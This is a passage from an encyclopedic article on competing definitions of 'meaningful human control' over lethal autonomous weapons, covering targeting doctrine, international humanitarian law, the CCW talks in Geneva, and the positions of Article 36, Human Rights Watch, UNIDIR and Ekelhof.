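# Meaningful human control over weapons systems: competing definitions and their role in the debate on lethal autonomous weapons

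## Autonomous weapons, targeting decisions and the rules that apply to them

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. It concerns how far people must understand, decide on and be able to limit the force that such a weapon applies. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, introduced the phrase into diplomacy. Campaigners, governments, lawyers and military officers have since argued over its meaning, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, and no definition is generally accepted. The dispute is partly about words and partly about military practice, because a strike involves many decisions and people disagree about which ones a person must make.

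### The steps of a strike

The Joint Targeting School's *Student Guide*, a US military textbook, divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, analysts work out which weapons would suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Targets that turn up during an operation go through a quicker sequence within the fifth phase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, divides this sequence into find, fix, track, target and engage.

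Suppose an air force wants to fly bombers through a defended region. Its commander sets the aim of disabling the enemy's air-defence radars for one night, and staff list the types of radar and their probable locations. During the night a sensor picks up a signal. Operators locate the source and identify it as an enemy radar and not, say, a civilian airport's. (Italy, in a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, places this positive identification in the "fix" step.) An officer selects that radar from several possible targets and orders the attack, a crew fires, and analysts then check whether the radar still works.

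Software can take over many of the steps in the middle of this example. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists the tasks that militaries have automated: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking those selected, timing the shot, and guiding the munition in its last seconds. Automating one of these tasks need not remove the person from the decision. A homing missile, for instance, steers itself towards a target that a pilot picked. That changes when machines perform every task from finding a target to attacking it, and CNAS reports that the US military has fielded weapons that do this. With such a weapon, the crew in the example would launch a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until its sensor registers a suitable target, and it would dive on a radar that fitted its programming. The commander would still have set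 the aim, chosen the area and ordered the launch, but nobody would have identified or selected that particular radar.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Selecting and attacking are its critical functions, and some texts add identifying. The fullest account of the mechanism is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, movement, weight or electromagnetic signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a target profile, which is the set of readings it treats as a target. For a type of military vehicle, the profile might combine an outline, an infrared signature and a speed. Moyes (2019), in *Target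 profiles*, a paper for Article 36, depicts the same process as a chain of sensor, analysis and force with no person involved. Anything that produces matching readings can therefore trigger a strike, even if the user did not intend to attack it.

This definition is based on function, so it includes some old and simple devices and does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines, the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and certain loitering munitions. Some of these weapons have an autonomous mode that the crew can leave switched off. When any of them operates autonomously, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger the strike, or precisely when and where it will happen.

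American policy uses nearly the same test. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), describes a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this wording kept the 2012 definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. Treaty campaigners use a similar definition. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) described weapons that select and engage targets through sensor processing instead of human input.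 Diplomats in Geneva have nevertheless spent years on an official characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the term used there.

The Turkish news outlet Anews distinguishes autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones, whose crews choose the target and decide to fire. Such a drone falls outside the definition even if an autopilot does the flying. The ICRC also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target someone has already defined, as well as targeting decision-support systems, which propose targets to people but do not release the weapon themselves. The distinction depends more on how the software is connected to the weapon than on what it computes. An image-recognition program on an analyst's screen gives advice, but if the same program can trigger a drone's warhead with nobody in between, the drone is an autonomous weapon.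 Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement an army used.

Another common set of terms describes the operator's position relative to a decision-making "loop". A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot strike without that person's approval. A person on the loop can only stop a weapon that otherwise strikes by itself, and a person out of the loop takes no part after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous ones.

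People use these labels loosely. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly covers supervised weapons that an operator can override, yet the Congressional Research Service describes such weapons as "human out of the loop". According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all the autonomous weapons now in use and can intervene, which puts that person on the loop. But the label doesn't specify how long the operator has to intervene, so a supervisor is on the loop whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to stop a strike. The ICRC also considers weapons so fast that nobody could intervene in time.

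### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no general treaty on autonomous weapons, but its existing rules apply to them as they do to any weapon. Three of those rules come up repeatedly in the debate.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similarly shaped trucks full of fleeing civilians could also trigger it.

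The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack on an air-defence radar on an empty hillside may therefore be lawful when an attack on an identical radar beside a block of flats is not. A pilot who picks the target can weigh each case separately, but someone who releases a loitering munition over a district containing both has to weigh them beforehand, without knowing which radar it will hit or who will be nearby.

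The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. A commander might, for example, have a choice between a munition that nobody can recall and one with a radio link through which an operator could abort the strike. In the ICRC's view, the rule may oblige the commander to use the weapon that allows intervention, if that is feasible and would spare civilians.

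Most of these duties apply to an "attack", a word that is broader in law than in ordinary speech. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so the term also covers a warship's gun shooting down an incoming missile.

Autonomous weapons make the term "attack" harder to apply. If a crew activates a system at noon and it strikes five vehicles by evening, lawyers may differ over whether that was one attack or five, and over whether the attack began at noon or when the first vehicle came into range. The ICRC holds that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and that each attack begins at activation. On this view, the user must judge, before activating the weapon, every strike it might carry out over the whole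 area and period of its operation. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that activation is the last point at which they can. It also points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

The ICRC, which is campaigning for a new treaty, acknowledges that views on the meaning of "attack" differ and that states disagree about what limits the existing rules imply. Requiring human control over each attack would be far less demanding if one attack could last a week and cover a province than if each strike counted as a separate attack.

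### The Geneva convention and its consensus rule

Governments have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which diplomats adopted in Geneva in October 1980. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists 128 parties. The convention's main text contains procedures, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in protocols attached to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol, because states agreed on it before anyone had used such a laser in war. The parallel is imperfect because many autonomous weapons are already in service.

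The parties took up LAWS in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. The group's task for 2024 and 2025 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without settling whether it would be a treaty.

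Article 8 of the CCW, formally the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1981), sets out how to add a protocol. A party first proposes one on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen of them, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states, which may agree on the protocol. A Review Conference, held every five years, can also consider a proposal. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and each state may choose whether to accept it.

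Article 8 does not mention consensus, as Disarmament Insight (2011) observed during an earlier dispute over cluster munitions. The rules of procedure do not add a consensus requirement, since Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers decisions back to Article 8. The requirement comes from practice. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records that when the parties adopted their rules in 2001, the conference president affirmed that they had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote.

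Decisions here require consensus, so a single party's objection can block them. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames a few countries for preventing progress on autonomous weapons at that year's Review Conference. A party can also block procedural decisions. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the participation of observers, and the meeting went ahead informally. At the Review Conference of November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries supported a treaty. Anews reports that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The conference gave the experts two more years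 and left the legal form open.

*Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, proposed that the parties to the CCW start voting. Every protocol is optional, so a majority could not bind the objectors, but it could adopt a protocol they oppose. However, a text adopted despite the objections of the main military powers might not restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons, and the CCW's preamble stresses the wish to have "the militarily significant States" take part.

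Governments at the Geneva talks have shared the aim of keeping human control from the start, but they differ on what humans should control. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the weapon, its critical functions, the attack, the targeting process and the final decision to use force. Four main positions have emerged. Article 36 and the treaty campaigners want control over each individual attack. UNIDIR's researchers look for control across the whole targeting process, an approach Ekelhof had urged in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), which argued that analysis should begin with how militaries actually choose targets. The ICRC would secure control by limiting the weapon's use, including its targets, area and time in operation. The United States asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over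 the use of force", which sets no fixed amount of human involvement.

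## Control over every individual attack, as Article 36 and treaty campaigners define it

### A reply to a British pledge

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but doubted that it ruled anything out, because of a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further, and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. The ministry expected distinction and proportionality to be particularly hard for a machine, but treated them as problems that better software might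 solve.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Even with a fully autonomous weapon, a person is expected to set some parameters of the mission first, so a government could field one and still claim that it was under human control. The paper therefore listed what control over an attack requires. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why a system has suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

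The paper also disputed the ministry's view of the law. Article 36 argued that proportionality requires a moral judgement and has no tipping point that a computer could find. It also argued that the law depends for its force on people who could break it and choose not to.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition Article 36 helped found, began its public campaign in the same month. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* quoted Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, demanding "meaningful human control over every individual attack". The phrase spread quickly among diplomats. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), two researchers at CNAS, described it as a major theme of the Geneva expert meeting of May 2014. Britain later adopted its own formula. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a defence strategy on artificial intelligence called weapons unacceptable if they select and attack targets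 without "context-appropriate human involvement".

### Two premises and four elements

Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, and the political scientist Heather Roff derived the requirement from two premises in their 2016 paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control the strike.

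Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for delegates in Geneva, illustrates both premises. A weapon that roamed freely, killing people and never reporting back, would be under no human control, and according to the memorandum no state is likely to defend it. An operator who pressed the button every time a light came on, with no other information, would be in the loop but not in control. The premises establish that some human control is necessary and that having a person fire the weapon is not enough, but not how much more is needed.

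Roff and Moyes approached that question by asking what gives people control over technology in general. Their first element is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A predictable weapon responds in expected ways, but this depends on its surroundings as well as its design. For example, a munition that picks out tanks in open desert may respond differently to tractors under snow. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and fails harmlessly when it does. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, includes a real example of imperfect reliability. One speaker put the success rate of Iron Dome, a system that intercepts incoming rockets, at almost 90 per cent, but said it had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. Transparency means that users can find out what the system is doing and why. It is missing if a screen marks a vehicle as hostile and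 the operator cannot find out why.

The second element is accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Users of sensor-fused shells may lack this information even when the weapon works as designed. Such a shell searches a predefined area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first object that matches. Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match. A gunner lacks accurate information about the technology if they think the shell recognises only armour, and about the context if they do not know that a school bus is on the road.

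The third requirement is timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene. Someone has to start the attack while the information behind it is still valid. Suppose a commander sends munitions against a barracks based on photographs from the previous day. The soldiers have since left, displaced families have moved in, and the munitions have no radio link for calling them off. A human made the judgement, but too early, and nobody could correct it. Roff and Moyes are surprisingly permissive about this requirement. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-out would satisfy part of a test for human control.

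The last element, accountability, covers the commander and the organisations that design, supply and maintain the weapon. It fails if, after a munition hits an ambulance, the commander blames the manufacturer's target profile, the manufacturer blames the commander's choice of area, and no rule settles which of them is accountable. Accountability also depends on control. International criminal law holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates. Roff and Moyes would apply the same doctrine to autonomous weapons by treating them strictly as tools, never as agents that could bear responsibility.

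### An adjective left open on purpose

Article 36 deliberately attached no quantity to the elements or to the word "meaningful". The word mainly signals that governments still have to define the control they require, the group explained (Article 36, 2016). It argued that critics who called the word vague had missed the point, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until somebody specified the elements. It also suspected that some diplomats disliked the formula simply because no state had proposed it.

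The organisation still preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and implies human meaning instead of a technical or bureaucratic procedure. "Appropriate" suggests a standard that changes with the context, while "effective" and "sufficient" direct attention to outcomes. But the adjective was never essential, and in 2014 Article 36's *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems* invited governments to reaffirm the principle with "sufficient" or "appropriate" if they preferred.

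Leaving the word "meaningful" open made it easy for governments with different interests to discuss the idea, but it also allowed a government to endorse human control without giving up any weapon. Roff and Moyes accepted that where to draw the final line would be a political choice.

### Why the unit is the attack

The other half of the phrase, "over individual attacks", does more to limit what a weapon may do. Article 36 chose to focus on attacks because the duties in the law of war apply to them.

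Additional Protocol I addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The organisation Article 36 takes this to mean human beings, who must apply the rules to each attack in the circumstances of the time. A machine may carry out a process that resembles these rules, such as firing at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but it does not apply the law. The organisation concludes that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement and a way to act on it in time.

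Roff and Moyes add that the judgement has to come at the tactical level of military planning, below the operational and strategic levels. A general's order to clear a province of enemy vehicles would therefore not count as control over the strikes that followed.

How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose that at noon a commander releases a drone with ten small guided munitions over a district of 100 square kilometres. The drone searches for rocket launchers and strikes one every six minutes, the last at one o'clock. Nine of the launchers are in empty fields, but the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill five civilians.

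If the whole hour counts as one attack, the law requires only one judgement, made at noon. The commander's information is six minutes old at the first strike and an hour old at the last, and by then people and vehicles have moved. The proportionality assessment is also looser, because the commander weighs the civilian harm expected across the whole district against the advantage of destroying ten launchers. Five deaths at the clinic might then look acceptable, even if the commander correctly forecast them. Article 36 fears that a large operation could pass the legal test on its overall expected results while including strikes that would be unlawful on their own.

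If the hour's strikes count as ten separate attacks, somebody must weigh five deaths against one launcher, and the deaths would be much harder to justify. An operator who makes a fresh judgement before each strike has up to six minutes to look at each launcher, notice the clinic and hold back the tenth munition. The military disadvantage is that the drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and a person to watch for the full hour. It also stops being an autonomous weapon in any practical sense, since someone approves every target.

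Article 36 reaches this result because it counts ten attacks and also demands that the machine wait between them. The ICRC counts in the same way but lets the user make all the judgements before activation.

Article 36 does not treat every explosion as a separate attack, and its 2013 paper accepts that one attack may include several target objects. According to the organisation, control ceases to be meaningful when a weapon undertakes multiple attacks "that require specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". If the ten launchers had been driving in convoy along a road under observation, a single judgement could have covered them all. Moyes told the ICRC's expert meeting that striking each vehicle in a group might be reasonable if the commander knows the bounded area that contains them. He added that the commander's understanding decreases as the area grows,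 and that the law alone does not specify when it becomes insufficient.

A fixed limit in square kilometres would not solve this. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area on land. In equally complex surroundings, however, a larger area or longer operation always means less predictability and so less control.

The rule is hardest to apply to defensive weapons. The C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at a base, may have to fire at several within seconds, and the legal term "attack" covers such defensive fire. No one could make a separate judgement about each shell. A speaker at the ICRC meeting nevertheless described considerable human control. The commander decides when to switch the system on and can stop it, the computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths, and the rounds destroy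 themselves if they miss. Asked about risks to civilians, the speaker said that no incidents of collateral damage had been reported in eleven years. Article 36 can accept such a system only if it treats a barrage as one attack. That is sensible, but a government could use the same flexibility to describe the drone's hour over the district as one attack.

Article 36 considers this risk a reason for adopting the standard. If autonomous weapons encourage armies to interpret "attack" more broadly, a rule that only requires compliance with existing law will become weaker. National weapon reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on new weapons, would weaken too, because states would be judging the weapons by a standard that the weapons had helped to loosen. A separate requirement of human control would push states back towards interpreting an attack as covering a smaller area and a shorter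 period. The argument is more persuasive about the danger than about the remedy, because a government willing to stretch "attack" could also stretch "meaningful".

### The campaign's components and its ban on targeting people

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) arranged the same ideas for use in a treaty. It drew on a list that the organisation and a Harvard law clinic had prepared for Stop Killer Robots the year before, and it divided meaningful human control into three sets of components:

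- Decision-making components give people the information and ability to decide. The operator should understand the surroundings, how the system works and what it might identify as a target, and should have enough time to deliberate.
- Technological components are features of the weapon, such as predictability, reliability, the ability to pass relevant information to the operator, and a means of intervening after activation.
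- Operational components limit when and where the weapon can operate and what it can target. They include the interval between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

This list includes limits on time and area as separate components, whereas Roff and Moyes discussed them as conditions for understanding the context. It omits accountability, which Human Rights Watch treats as something that control makes possible, because holding a person liable for a system beyond human control would be legally difficult and perhaps unjust.

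Human Rights Watch also changes the object of control to "the use of force", a term that also applies to policing and to decisions throughout the targeting process. This wording avoids the argument over how many attacks an hour contains, but negotiators face the same problem when they decide how long a weapon may operate and over how large an area. The organisation prefers "control" to "judgment" because control includes the actions that make a weapon follow human intentions as well as the reasoning behind them, and the commander in the barracks example had exercised judgment but lacked control.

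Stop Killer Robots now asks for two prohibitions and for rules on the autonomous weapons that remain. *Our policies* describes the first prohibition as a ban on systems that do not allow for meaningful human control. Its examples are weapons whose location or duration of operation nobody can limit, and weapons whose mission parameters could change during an operation without human approval. A drone that widened its own search area after finding nothing would be of the latter type. Users of permitted weapons would have to understand the system and the specific context well enough to predict the system's effects.

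The second prohibition covers autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control". The coalition argues that such systems reduce people to objects by processing them through sensors, and that this dehumanises soldiers as much as civilians. Human Rights Watch adds that target profiles of people could rely on age, gender or race, or that biased software could produce discriminatory results. The ICRC wants a similar ban for its own reasons.

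This demand rests on an objection to how a person is selected for death, and does not follow from the idea of control. The operator of a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a fenced strip of ground at night may know the strip thoroughly, watch it continuously and be able to switch the gun off at once. The gun could therefore satisfy every one of Roff and Moyes's elements, but the campaign would still ban it. A munition that recognises only military trucks would be permitted, subject to rules, even though its strikes would kill the drivers, because the line depends on what the sensors look for.

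The campaign's position has become harder to advance in Geneva. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, Stop Killer Robots complained that governments had not addressed weapons that target people, and warned that talks increasingly focused on legal compliance might play down the broader importance of human control. Earlier in the year, in *Box V* (2026), the coalition had told the experts that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key component of such control. In another statement to the same session, it said that understanding a weapon's effects depends on predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text dropped its references to both.

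### Thresholds or a checklist

The campaigners' texts can be read as requiring a weapon to reach a certain level on every element, or as only listing matters to consider. A government that wanted to comply would need to know which reading applies. Roff and Moyes call their elements "working tools", neither definitive nor exhaustive, yet they also require "sufficient" predictability, information, opportunity to intervene and accountability. Article 36 writes of tests of sufficiency in all these areas. The elements are therefore worded as thresholds, but nobody has set the level that counts as sufficient.

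It is also unclear whether strength in one element of control can make up for weakness in another. The C-RAM's operator has very little time to stop a particular shot but knows the protected area well and runs the system for limited periods. If each element has its own minimum, the weapon may fail because the operator has too little time to intervene. It probably passes if the elements are judged together, as Roff and Moyes imply when they say these "cumulatively" constitute meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch says no component is enough by itself, which leaves open whether all are necessary.

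The wording on timely intervention varied in 2016. Article 36 wrote in its paper for the Geneva meeting in April that some capacity for such intervention "may be necessary" for a weapon that operates over a longer period. In the version of Moyes's talk that the ICRC published in August, a clear capacity "will be necessary". A long-endurance munition without a radio link might be acceptable under the first wording but not under the second.

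The campaigners reply that negotiators should supply the values but can't begin until states accept the obligation. Article 36 argues that even a broadly framed duty would make national weapon reviews more consistent, since every reviewer would at least have to ask about human control. Human Rights Watch observes that international law already uses phrases such as "effective control" and "overall control", where the adjective excludes merely nominal control.

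This answers the charge that the standard is empty. The elements make it possible to rank different uses of the same weapon. For example, a user has more control when the weapon operates for ten minutes over a closed firing range than when it operates for a day over a city. But the elements don't establish the point at which a use becomes unlawful. The comparison with "effective control" is of limited help here, because a court can decide after the event whether a commander controlled her troops, while engineers and officers need to know beforehand how much predictability is enough.

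Article 36 proposed looking for the missing values in states' existing practice. Its November 2013 memorandum asked states to explain in detail how they kept control over weapons already in their arsenals, including the limits they set on area and time. Much of that information is secret. Article 36 had found in April 2013 that Britain published neither its weapon reviews nor its rules of engagement.

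## UNIDIR's analyses and control across the whole targeting process

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied autonomous weapons since 2013. It is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. It publishes research for diplomats, but it has no vote in the CCW and its reports do not express UN policy. Its researchers have mostly offered governments ways of analysing human control rather than a definition to adopt. Their work has also shifted attention from the moment of attack, which Article 36 had focused on, to the decisions that planners, intelligence staff and commanders make beforehand.

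### A frame for discussion

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) examined whether "meaningful human control" could organise the new debate and perhaps become the basis of an international norm. The paper credits Article 36 with coining the phrase but traces "human control" further back. In 2010, experts convened in Berlin by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars, had warned of losing human control over lethal force. The 2012 US directive used the same words in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. Both supporters and opponents of greater autonomy were therefore already speaking of human control.

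By 2014 many people had shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack, and urged people to specify which they meant. "Control" was ambiguous too. Some took it to require an operator who watches the system and makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack. Others thought engineers could provide enough control by designing a weapon that works reliably and predictably, even if nobody approves each target. The first interpretation rules out weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, while the second could permit many of them.

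UNIDIR nevertheless saw advantages in the phrase. Officials and the public could use it without technical training. It focused on something all states might want to keep, so they did not have to predict how robotics would develop. It was consistent with IHL and left room for ethical concerns that purely legal or technical approaches tend to push aside. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, later took up UNIDIR's description of the phrase as a "common language for discussion".

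According to UNIDIR, states would have to answer seven questions before they could turn this language into a norm. These included how the phrase differs from alternatives such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", what exactly people must control, and what would give assurance that they do. States would also have to say whether the norm would cast doubt on weapons already in service. UNIDIR cited Scharre's observation that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in Geneva that May. Finally, states would have to explain how people control a weapon after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and how they do so when two advanced armies fight faster than anyone can follow.

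UNIDIR's remaining question was whether meaningful human control was equally necessary at every stage of targeting, since control in military usage includes collecting intelligence, identifying the target, assessing proportionality and deciding to attack. This question anticipated much of UNIDIR's later work.

The institute didn't think states necessarily needed a precise definition of meaningful human control, because the law of war prohibits "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. It examined eight parameters that affect control and doubted several obvious safeguards. States could restrict a weapon to certain surroundings, but armies have always used weapons in places they were not designed for. States could also limit how long a weapon operates, as treaties already do for some mines, but a crew might reactivate it when the period ended. Predictability was also complicated, because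 a weapon's action may be foreseeable when the result is not. A munition might strike a lorry exactly as programmed and release the chlorine it was carrying.

The other parameters were the user's knowledge of the weapon, whether it targets objects or people, whether it moves, what standard of legal compliance it must meet, and how others could verify that a state respects the norm. On compliance, UNIDIR pointed out that armies expect soldiers to obey the law every time and can punish those who don't, but no machine works perfectly or can be punished. States would have to decide whether they could lawfully deploy a weapon they knew would sometimes break the rules.

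UNIDIR also weighed two other ways of framing the debate. Under the first, the only criterion would be whether a weapon predictably complies with IHL. Engineers could, in theory, test this before deployment and compare the weapon with human soldiers. However, test conditions may not match the battlefield, and designers would have to replace legal judgements with data that a computer can read. UNIDIR's example was an algorithm that classified all males aged 15 to 45 as combatants. The approach also assumes that existing law covers every ethical concern.

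The second alternative would require human intent behind every potentially lethal decision to attack. This reflects a common objection to automated killing, that a person could die without anyone intending it. But it is unclear whose intent would count. If a programmer's intention to destroy any vehicle with a certain heat signature were enough, the requirement would exclude very little. UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control covers both predictability and intent, so supporters of the three approaches already had common ground.

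### Control before take-off

Ekelhof addressed the question of stages in her work on targeting, which the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned. She spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and joined targeting courses and war games. Her research provided some of the evidence about existing practice that Article 36 had asked governments to supply, although outsiders can't check most of the conversations.

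She objects to how the debate uses the term "critical functions". Diplomats usually use it to mean steps the weapon performs, above all selecting and attacking a target. In a NATO operation, however, people select targets in several phases, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets before the targeting process begins. The joint force commander turns the council's political aims into military objectives. Staff then vet, validate and nominate particular targets.

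Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of this work. She also found that autonomous technologies seemed to be arriving first in intelligence branches, which have to process growing amounts of data. She therefore argues that the debate should shift from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. Software might increase human control by giving commanders a better understanding of the area, but it might reduce control if nobody thinks through how people and machines should divide the work.

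People can lose control of the targeting process even without software, and a long chain of human decisions doesn't guarantee that anyone is thinking about the purpose of a strike. Ekelhof quotes a US Air Force warning that staff absorbed in daily details may lose sight of the commander's aims, so that operations turn into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

### One planned air strike

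*Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018), a post on an ICRC blog, illustrates the argument with a routine mission. An F-16 is sent to bomb a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. It carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. The military has known about the compound long enough to plan the strike in advance.

Most of the important decisions come before take-off. Military personnel at the operational level, including intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander, have examined the compound and validated it as a target. Staff have worked out its coordinates and the points the bombs should hit, estimated that the risk to civilians is low if the crew follows certain precautions, and recommended the number and type of bombs. The pilot receives all this in a target package, along with the weather forecast.

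In the air, the pilot follows the sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the compound mostly means flying within bombing range of it. Fixing it normally requires positive identification, but the pilot can't see the compound and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier validation. Tracking takes little effort because the target does not move. The "target" step usually involves questions of law, civilian harm and danger to friendly forces. Here the staff have already dealt with them, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and details such as the angle of impact, if nobody did so before take-off. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may also have permission to strike without calling tactical command for approval.

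The bomb's computer then suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb guides itself to the coordinates. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit, and others have to find out what it destroyed.

The pilot in this example resembles Article 36's operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof accepts that the case can be argued either way. The pilot makes no informed judgement about the compound during the flight, but does release the bomb expecting a particular effect on a known target. She suggests it may be better to ask how the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions than whether the pilot has meaningful human control. She calls this distributed control, because it is divided among many people, and sometimes technologies, at different stages.

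Ekelhof's criticism applies to some versions of Article 36's position more than others. In its 2013 paper, the organisation asked what planners know as well as what the operator knows, so the strike on the compound could satisfy that version. Roff and Moyes's requirement of human judgement at the tactical level is harder to meet, because the people who validated the compound worked one step higher, at the operational level. An ordinary strike from a crewed aircraft would fail this requirement unless the pilot's trust in the briefing counts as a judgement.

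The weather, the fixed target and the choice of bomb all reduce the pilot's role in this case. In dynamic targeting, when a target appears during an operation, there is less time for preparation and the pilot's part in ensuring legal compliance may be quite different. However, Ekelhof notes that pilots on such missions may receive so little information that they don't know what type of target they are attacking or why. She concludes that each situation may need its own form of control, and warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

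Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued from the same doctrine that armies could in many situations lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input. They would have to follow steps similar to NATO's, and people would still have to make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon in the circumstances at the time.

### Three levels of decision and three kinds of definition

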